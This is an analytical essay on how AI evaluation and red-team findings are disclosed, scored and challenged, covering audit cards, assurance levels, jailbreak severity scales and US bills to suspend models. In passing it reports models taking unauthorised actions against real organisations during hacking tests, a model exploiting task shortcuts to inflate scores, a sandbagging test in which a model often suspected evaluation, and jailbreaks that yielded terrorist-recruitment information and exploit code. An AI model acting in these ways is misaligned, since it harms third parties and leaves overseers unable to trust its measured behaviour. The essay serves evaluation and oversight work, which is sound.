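US officials have withheld test findings for reasons that apparently had little to do with security. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's Llama language model and Synthesia's video avatar generator. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

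NIST never published the completed report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. These accounts are anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive is unproven. In The Decoder's account, no one says the report was withheld because its findings would have helped attackers.

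The number 139 is almost useless without the report, because readers cannot tell how serious the failures were, how many were variations on the same trick, or how many attempts the participants made. Representatives of the companies attended and could take the findings back to their employers, but organisations that used the same systems could not. NIST could have published the severity of the failures and the number for each system without releasing any working prompts. The participants also found that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to use, which is the kind of criticism an immature testing method needs.

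The UK's AI Security Institute has published much more about its recent tests, including its own mistakes. In the summer of 2026, it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Nolan, the institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. Readers can therefore see that the total overstates how many different things went wrong. The institute also disclosed that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

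The institute might have had to reveal that episode anyway, because it had affected outsiders. Its December 2026 report on another hacking test is better evidence of its openness. The report named the models, so their developers can dispute the result. It also disclosed an error in the test's setup that readers would probably never have discovered themselves. Knowing about the error, they can give the result less weight. The institute did not have to publish a working attack to disclose the error.

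The British institute may not report every mistake, since it still chooses what to publish. According to the Associated Press, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the institute's budget. But CAISI was publishing evaluations until officials told it to stop, so a lack of money does not explain why it no longer does.

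## What should be disclosed about an evaluation and its authors?

The AI Security Institute chose to reveal the error in its hacking test. Several groups have proposed standard lists of what evaluators should disclose, so that readers depend less on such choices. Under the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests, developers explain how a test worked but not who ran it, while other proposals also cover the testers.

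### Audit cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, want every evaluation report to describe six things, either on a separate card or within a system card:

- The auditors: their expertise, experience and background.
- The scope: the version tested, the risks considered, anything left out, and what changes would make the results obsolete.
- The method: how the test worked and how readers should interpret the scores.
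- Access and resources: what the auditors could see, and how much time, computing power and money they had.
- Integrity: how someone chose the auditors, who paid them, what their contract forbade, and any conflicts of interest.
- Review: who checked the work, and how outsiders can send corrections.

Auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They would not have to identify themselves, because the card can describe their backgrounds anonymously and as a group.

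Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 existing reports, published between October 2023 and February 2025, to see what was missing. They scored each item from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for scope and 1.15 for method, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, and three described their background. None stated what would make its results obsolete.

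All seven reports from outside evaluators, including METR and the AI Security Institute, scored zero on integrity. The three reports that scored above zero were all developers' own papers, and they mostly described the terms for people who supplied human comparison scores. These scores measure openness, not quality, so a report could get full marks for review by saying that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

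Experts told Staufer and colleagues that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their work. Readers cannot do this when the evaluator is unnamed, so a card would help most then. It would show whether the evaluators had relevant skills and a reason to please the developer. But the card contains only what the evaluators choose to write, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that false entries would be hard to detect. Filling it in also takes time, which is scarce for a team with four days to test a model.

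### AI Assurance Levels

Readers may know who did an audit but not how far to rely on it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in every report. An AAL describes how much confidence a conclusion deserves, unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe only what a tester can see.

| Level | Typical work | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
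|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with black-box access and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of work with grey-box access, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
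| AAL-3 (high) | Oversight over several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous verification, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and the top two levels not yet feasible. SecureBio's four working days with GPT-6 Astra are shorter than the few weeks usual for AAL-1. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives a team of six people four months, which is closer to AAL-2 in length, although the level does not depend on length alone.

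An audit's assurance level (AAL) shows how much its conclusions depend on unverified information from the company. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, while at AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves.

The auditor would write a report giving the scope and any exclusions, the level, the conclusions, the reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary for everyone else, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. For example, if Anthropic's summary claimed that METR's testing "was consistent with" Anthropic's own conclusion, METR would have to say whether that fairly represented its work.

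Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and lead auditors to own no direct stake in the company they audit. They suggest that lead auditors might sign their findings, citing evidence that signatures improved financial audits. Other studies of signature requirements found little or no effect, so a signature is probably less useful to readers than knowing who paid for the audit.

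Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from more demand for audits. The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are very uncertain. But readers can use the scale without trusting its authors, because the paper lists what each level could miss.

### What evaluators can withhold

A full description of a test can be dangerous. Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out a minimum that evaluators should disclose and says what they may hold back. At a minimum, they should give:

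- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to;
- an outline of the method;
- the model or system tested, with its settings;
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty;
- any potential conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

To show why uncertainty matters, the institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly be from 74% to 89%. Another model that scored 87% might therefore be no better.

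Evaluators may withhold dangerous test questions, jailbreak methods, and questions that would become useless once later models had trained on them. If they withhold a dangerous dataset, they should explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps give harmless made-up examples. They can send the details of a jailbreak securely to the developer or a government institute and describe it publicly in general terms. These disclosures make it harder to use secrecy to hide a weak test, though readers still cannot inspect the questions.

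Amazon could have disclosed most of the items on this list in June 2026 without helping an attacker. It could have named the models it tested, explained that it had reworded requests as repair work, given the number of attempts, and reported its investment in Anthropic. Readers would have known why the result might matter and why some experts thought it minor, even if Amazon had withheld every prompt.

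The AI Security Institute describes the Canadian post as a case for "maximum transparency", but the minimum list does not include evaluators' names, qualifications or pay. The post belongs to a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies. The network's longer guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with a report like Amazon's, where the dispute was over what a jailbreak meant.

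### What OpenAI asks of outside evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on whether a result means what it appears to mean. OpenAI wants evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's abilities, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models. It also wants them to describe the tasks, the exact system and its safeguards, the budget (attempts, time and cost), and how they got the model's best performance. They should also report how they checked for results that could mislead, subject to security and confidentiality.

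METR's test of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, shows how much these checks can matter. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks, and the estimate fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

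The testing budget can matter as much. In one set of hacking tests, the AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (small units of text) instead of 10 million, and performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that score was a lower limit on ability. Tests of safeguards can miss a serious jailbreak if testers put in too little effort, and can exaggerate the danger if they put in far more than a real attacker could.

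Some disclosures make a good result less reassuring. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But Apollo also reported that in 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. The model might therefore behave differently when it does not suspect a test.

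OpenAI's recommendations do not cover who the evaluators are, who paid them or what contract they signed. An evaluator could follow every recommendation without revealing that the developer had chosen and paid for the test. OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable because many users will rely on Codex, but it makes part of an outside test depend on the developer's software.

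### Reporting a flaw without giving a name

Longpre and Appel propose a standard AI Flaw Report for people who find a single flaw and may not have done a full evaluation. The finder records the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates, and adds tags to help the developer decide what to fix first. If the flaw concerns the model's answers, the finder should also measure how often relevant prompts produce the bad answer.

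The form doesn't need the finder's name because the developer can try to reproduce the flaw. If an anonymous finder reports that a certain kind of prompt produced dangerous instructions in 14 of 50 attempts, the developer's staff can try the same kind of prompt 50 times themselves.

Staff cannot check an anonymous judgement that the model is too dangerous to release by rerunning a test, because it depends on what evidence the sender saw, what they left out, how likely they think misuse is, and how much risk they would accept. Staff would also want to know the sender's experience and interests, which anonymity hides. The sender can help by splitting the judgement into claims that staff can check, such as a safeguard that fails on certain requests, but must still explain why those failures make the risk unacceptable. Marking a flaw as urgent is also a judgement, and the Fable 5 dispute showed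 that repeating the prompt does not settle whether the flaw is urgent.

Similar models often share flaws, so Longpre and Appel also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone affected, which could include other developers, companies that host the models, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of a sensitive flaw after a delay that gave companies time to fix it. If such a centre had received Amazon's report, it could have sent it to OpenAI and Moonshot as well as Anthropic. Officials might then have learned sooner that other companies' models could do the same thing, which was relevant to whether to restrict only Anthropic's.

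### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, the main report on a model's safety goes to the AI Office, the EU regulator. Staufer and colleagues examined the third draft, from March 2025, which covered the auditors' expertise and background, the scope and method of their work, and their resources. The draft apparently required developers to check outside evaluators for conflicts of interest, but not to disclose those conflicts in the report.

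The final Code followed in July 2025. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the Code's third appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its own design supports the result, and external validity if the result holds outside the test. These rules address the quality of the evidence, and a regulator can more easily check than the public whether a developer has met them.

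California requires more public disclosure. Under SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, certain developers must publish a safety framework and post a report before making a new frontier model available, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In that report, the largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

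A duty to describe an evaluation requires much less disclosure than an audit card. A brief reference to unnamed "third-party evaluators", like xAI's for Grok 4.20, might satisfy it. SB 53 also does not require developers to commission outside testing. A draft from July 2025 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature left this requirement out of the final law. The law does let members of the public report possible critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

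California's newer laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate the auditors. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from conducting certain AI audits starting 1 January 2029. To register, auditors must give the state their name, qualifications and standard procedures. They cannot take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Each report must include the audit's scope, its results and the documentation behind them, and auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

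SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme in which the state can recognise "independent verification organizations". It takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, though Mondaq notes that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability if its AI causes harm.

The registration rules cover audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A rival's red-team report on a new model would probably not count as such an audit, so the rules would not have required Amazon to disclose anything about its test of Fable 5. California is stricter about companion chatbots. A law Newsom signed a day later requires their operators to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

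The state may go further on frontier models. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring forward the timetable for both auditing laws, and Mondaq reports that some deadlines moved by about a year. He also asked experts for recommendations within two months on embedding an independent verification organisation in each frontier AI company and on independently verifying the reports that companies file under state law, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Verification would address a weakness of SB 53, which otherwise leaves readers to trust the developer's description of an outside test.

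### A disclosure form for an unnamed team

A one-page form can combine the proposals. The example below describes an invented test of an invented model by a team whose members stay unnamed.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Question | Can attackers find a universal jailbreak that gets working attack code from the model? The team did not test the model's abilities without safeguards. |
| Authors | Four people. The developer knows their names. The public does not, because criminals might pressure them for their methods. |
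| Expertise | All have more than five years' experience in security testing. Two have found universal jailbreaks that other developers confirmed. |
| Payment | The developer chose the team and paid a flat fee of $90,000, whatever the result. |
| Conflicts | The developer provided a third of the team's income last year. One member worked for a rival until eight months ago. None owns shares in either company. |
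| Access | The release version with all safeguards on, for 12 working days. The team could not see the model's reasoning or the filters' rules. |
| Method | 20 attack campaigns of 12 hours each. Success meant working code for at least eight of ten requests chosen in advance. |
| Baseline | The same procedure succeeded in six of ten campaigns against an older model with a known universal jailbreak. |
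| Result | No universal jailbreak. One narrow jailbreak produced working code for two of the ten requests, and the developer reproduced it. |
| Redactions | The public version omits the prompts and transcripts, which the developer has. At the developer's request, it also omits a description of one filter. The team considers this unimportant to its conclusion. |
| Expiry | The result no longer applies if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. |

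The baseline is the most useful entry for judging the clean result because it shows that the team could find a universal jailbreak when one existed. Ten campaigns are a small sample, so the true success rate against the older model might have been only 30%. Even at that rate, 20 failures in a row against an equally weak model would have a chance of less than 1 in 1,000, if the campaigns were independent. The new model is therefore very probably harder for this team to break.

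Twenty failed attack campaigns do not establish safety, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14% per campaign, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who ran ten similar campaigns would have nearly an 80% chance of at least one success. The true rate may be far lower, but a reader who knows the number of campaigns can see that 20 are too few to show it.

Readers can also see that the developer chose the testers and provided much of their income, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. They can see that the testers had no access to the filters' rules, which might have helped them find more weaknesses. If the developer fixes the narrow jailbreak by changing a filter, the expiry condition applies and the clean result no longer covers the product on sale.

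The public must take much of the form on trust. It cannot confirm that the team has the experience it claims, that the team ran only 20 campaigns against the new model, or that the missing description of the filter is unimportant. The developer could vouch for the names and the logs, but it also wants a clean result, so its word would add little to that part of the report. Its confirmation of the narrow jailbreak is more persuasive, because the developer is admitting a fault in its own product.

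The form would probably not satisfy AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, because the standard covers the evaluator's identity, according to Brundage and colleagues. It might also fail to keep the team anonymous, since so few organisations do this work that rivals might recognise two people who had found universal jailbreaks and a colleague who had changed jobs eight months earlier. The team could instead write that the colleague had changed jobs "within the past two years", which would be almost as useful to readers. Leaving out the former job would protect that person better, but it would also hide a reason to doubt the report.

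## How can a finding be challenged without exposing its source or a dangerous method?

Courts have dealt with a similar problem for much longer than AI companies have, such as when they weigh an anonymous caller's tip or intelligence that a government will not show the other side. Their rules can partly guide AI testing, although a model differs from a suspect or a witness in important ways.

### Evidence that one side cannot test

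In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told police that a woman would leave a particular flat at a particular time, get into a brown estate car with a broken tail light and drive to a named motel with cocaine. Officers watched her take the most direct route towards the motel and stopped her just before she reached it. The US Supreme Court called it a close case but allowed the stop, because the officers had confirmed predictions that a stranger was unlikely to have been able to make.

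Ten years later, in *Florida v. J.L.*, an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found the man and the gun, but the Court unanimously ruled the search unlawful. Anyone walking past could have described the shirt, and the police had confirmed nothing about the gun before they searched. The Court refused to make a general exception for tips about guns, though it left open whether a report of a bomb might justify a search with less confirmation.

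An official who receives an anonymous jailbreak report can use the same distinction. Confirming that the report names the right model and imitates its style of answer is like confirming the shirt described in a police tip. The official needs to confirm the dangerous part, such as whether the model really writes working attack code. The comparison is imperfect because a police stop delays one person for minutes, while withdrawing a model can affect hundreds of millions of users. But officials can have a model tested while it is still on sale, whereas the police often cannot check for a gun without the search that the tip is meant to justify.

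In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution entitled a company to see and rebut the unclassified evidence behind a national security decision against it, but not to see the classified evidence. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. After a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), President Obama ordered the company to sell them.

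Anthropic was in a similar position on 12 June 2026, when it said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view of Claude Fable 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But it might have struggled to rely on *Ralls*, because Ralls stood to lose property it already owned, and a court might treat a new licence requirement differently. The main export-control statute also exempts such decisions from most ordinary rules on agency procedure and court review, although a constitutional claim may still be possible. The court in *Ralls* also ruled almost two years after the president's order, and a frontier model would probably be obsolete after that long.

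In *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered two criminal cases in which the jury heard a statement from a witness the defence could not question. In the first, prosecutors accused a doctor of indecently assaulting two patients, one of whom died before the trial after giving a statement to police. The court found the trial fair because two friends testified that she had told them about the assault soon afterwards, and the defence could question the other patient, whose account was very similar. In the second case, the only witness who claimed to have seen Tahery stab a man was too afraid to testify. The court found that trial unfair because the witness's statement was decisive and nothing made up for the defence's inability to question the witness.

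This reasoning suits an employee's warning better than a jailbreak. If an anonymous engineer reports that executives ignored a failed test, the claim depends on the engineer's honesty and memory, so an official should look for records or a second witness before relying on it. Once another laboratory has reproduced a jailbreak, the finding no longer depends on the honesty or memory of the person who reported it. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones, while an official who leaves a dangerous model in use puts other people at risk.

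When a British court hears secret evidence, a special advocate may represent the person excluded from the hearing. Special advocates are lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue against it in closed hearings. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security and later extended it to other proceedings. Once special advocates have seen the secret evidence, they normally cannot discuss the case with the excluded person without permission, so an advocate who suspects that a meeting had an innocent explanation might be unable to ask what it was. The country's highest court reduced this problem in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). It ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

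A developer could have a similar representative, a technical expert with clearance who examines classified test results on its behalf. The ban on discussion would seriously limit the expert, who may need the developer's engineers to explain how a filter works. But the expert could rerun the test, whereas a lawyer cannot recreate what a witness remembers. *AF* also suggests how much the developer itself needs to know. According to an Anthropic source, officials at first cited only a "national security threat", which gave the company's engineers nothing to check. Without naming Amazon or revealing a prompt, officials could have told them that Fable 5 wrote exploit code when users asked it to repair known flaws. The engineers could then have started work.

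### Retests, comparisons and replies

The simplest way to protect a source is to have a second evaluator repeat the finding under a confidentiality agreement. Giving the developer the original prompts can expose the source, because the developer can search its logs for the account that sent them. The second evaluator can instead learn the technique, write new prompts and run them from its own account. The developer can then use the new prompts to reproduce the attack and fix the weakness, while only the official and the second evaluator need to know who found it.

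If another organisation repeats the test, one more organisation learns a dangerous method, and in such a small field that organisation may depend on the same developer for access. A retest also protects some sources better than others. If only five employees knew about an internal test, repeating it could reveal that one of them had talked.

The second evaluator can run the same attack on weaker models already in public use. Anthropic made this comparison for Fable 5, but an outsider's would be more convincing, especially if the evaluator chose the models and the number of attempts in advance. The evaluator could publish each model's success rate without releasing any prompts.

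The purpose of the restriction determines whether the comparison should affect the decision. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches. Under the incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model gives an adversary something new. Under the capability-based approach, a dangerous ability justifies control even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks the capability-based approach has a stronger case than its critics admit, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. This approach is also easier to administer, since judging what is new requires detailed knowledge of every other model.

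The incremental approach makes more sense for an emergency order against a single product. Withdrawing one model while eight others offer the same help protects few people. If officials believe all nine are too dangerous, they need a rule that covers them all.

The developer should also be able to reply in writing, saying which facts it accepts, which it disputes and what evidence it has. A page limit would stop a large company from overwhelming a small evaluator with objections. The official could then answer each main objection in writing, much as OpenAI recorded why it declined some of its assessors' recommendations on gpt-oss.

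If the two sides still disagree, a neutral reviewer can examine the full finding, the reply to it, and the source's identity and interests, then publish a short conclusion. CAISI has the technical skills but is part of the department that restricted Fable 5, so it would have been a poor choice in that case. A panel could be more credible if the source and the developer could each object to members with a conflict of interest.

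### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Sometimes an evaluator also has secrets to protect from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses sets to define the problem. Each side has a set *P* of information it wants to keep private and a set *R* of information it requires from the other. A privacy problem exists if the developer's *P* overlaps with the evaluator's *R*, or if the evaluator's *P* overlaps with the developer's *R*. If both overlaps exist, the problem is mutual.

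A developer may want to obscure which version of a model it has submitted for evaluation, either to protect trade secrets or because it could submit a cautious version and sell a more useful one. The evaluator needs to know that the version it tests is the one being sold. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would distinguish it from other versions without disclosing how it works.

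The evaluator may want to hide its questions and scoring rules so that the developer cannot train a model to pass. This is difficult when the evaluator has to send every question through the developer's servers. The risk of exposure was one reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully held-out one. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing methods do little to protect evaluators' privacy, and they explore cryptography and secure hardware as solutions.

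One hardware approach runs the model and the test together in a sealed part of a chip, so neither side can read the other's data. Only the agreed result comes out, with a digital signature showing which software ran. A cryptographic hash, which acts as a fingerprint of a file, is a much simpler tool. The evaluator can publish a hash of its prompts before the test, and the developer can publish one of the model. Each can later prove to a reviewer that its file hasn't changed, without having published it.

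These methods can make a finding harder to challenge. A developer that sees only a score cannot tell whether the scoring software counted refusals as successful attacks. After the test, the evaluator could reveal a random sample of its questions and stop using those questions. If the software scored 20 of 200 questions wrongly, a random sample of 20 would include at least one error about 89% of the time. The developer could then ask a neutral reviewer to check the rest.

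If the finding is a jailbreak, the evaluator can hide the method from the public and its own identity from the developer. But it can rarely hide the method from the developer for long, because the developer has to understand the method to repair the safeguard.

### Who should score a jailbreak?

Even when everyone agrees that a jailbreak works, they may disagree about how serious it is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners in Project Glasswing. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers add up points on four axes:

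- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A score of 4 means it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
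- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Scorers can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

Suppose a tester asks a model to write routine checks for repaired software, and the checks contain working exploits for 12 of 40 known flaws. Two other public models produce ten of the same exploits. A user needs about an hour to turn each exploit into an attack. The tester found the technique in two days and has told only the developer. The table uses an assumed scale of 0 to 4 for every axis.

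| Axis | Developer's score | Tester's score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because other models already provide nearly all of this | 3, because no other public model produced two of the exploits |
| Breadth | Not scored | 2, because it works on several kinds of flaw but fails on most of the 40 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 2, because each attack takes an hour |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0, because the tester has kept it confidential |
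| Result | CJS-0 | 7 points out of 16, which then set the minimum level |

The developer and the tester agree on the facts, and their dispute comes entirely from two exploits. A second evaluator could narrow it by testing both exploits on more models, with more attempts.

Amazon's exploit demonstration would probably be CJS-0 on this scale, because eight other models reproduced it. The draft therefore incorporates the argument Anthropic had just made to the government. That argument is reasonable for one finding, but the baseline for comparison changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it just before then would have been severe, but today it would add nothing because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, if several developers release equally unsafe models, a jailbreak of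 any one of them may score zero.

The discoverability rule also has a weakness, because it scores a technique 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if the technique took only two days to find. Other people may find it just as quickly.

Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for its own review. The developer knows its safeguards best, but a low score protects its product. The finder may want credit or may work for a rival. Both should therefore score the finding separately and publish all four scores. If their levels differ, a neutral reviewer could set the level, and officials could use it when they consider a restriction. The public would learn why the two sides disagreed without seeing the technique.

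### Who could block a model, and on what proof?

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to act on such findings. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed emergency procedure of these bills, and was still pending in committee according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". There must be a risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

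The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The order would have to include its preliminary basis, the conditions for lifting it and any corrective action that would remove the risk. It would expire within 45 days.

The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer would receive all the information the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. The Secretary would publish final orders and explain any redactions.

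This would give developers a much better chance to answer than Anthropic had in June, but it would not protect sources well. The hearing rules make no exception for a source's identity, so an anonymous employee could be exposed if the Secretary had relied on knowing who they were. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer, and courts could review a provisional order before a final one only on constitutional grounds.

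The Act also does not settle how to treat weaker models. One kind of catastrophic risk is help with weapons that is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that help from rival models is public. But the Act separately excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), which suggests that a rival model's answers should not count.

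The Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. Anthropic (2026) suggested a threshold of 10²⁵ in its June framework for regulating advanced AI, and warned that dangerous models may need less computation over time.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Under the draft bill that Politico published in October, the Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model but could not suspend it itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage resemble the FRONTIER Act's, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators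 would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates thought the draft asked for too much proof. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that officials would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would not have to defer to their judgment. The draft would also require the court to consider the harm to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin's comments appear in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. By contrast, Calvin had called the FRONTIER Act "very much a step in the right direction", according to Capitol Releases.

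Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock objected that the evaluators would need no government licence, so they might compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Bullock also saw a reason to limit the shutdown power, since a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse it, which Anthropic had an obvious reason to worry about after June.

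Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard cannot be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Yet CNA reports that the draft would bar every other federal department and official from suspending a model. Both can be true only if the ban exempts some national security grounds, in which case officials could repeat the June order under the same law.

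Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, with a formal procedure and a quick challenge in court. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge decides before the model goes offline, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the model can go offline at once but the court challenge may come weeks later.

Other proposals range from compulsory approval to tests that cannot block a release. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

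| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Trigger or proof | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order lasts up to 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk, with no adequate alternative | Commerce cannot act alone |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A serious incident outside testing | Covers only systems offered to others |
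| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, through its recommendations | Review before release | Developer may release if the government misses its deadline |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Nobody, though CAISI must test the model | None | Developer may release after a deadline |
| National AI Charter Act (outline only) | Federal officials, by withholding approval | Developer must demonstrate safety | Applies to high-risk systems |

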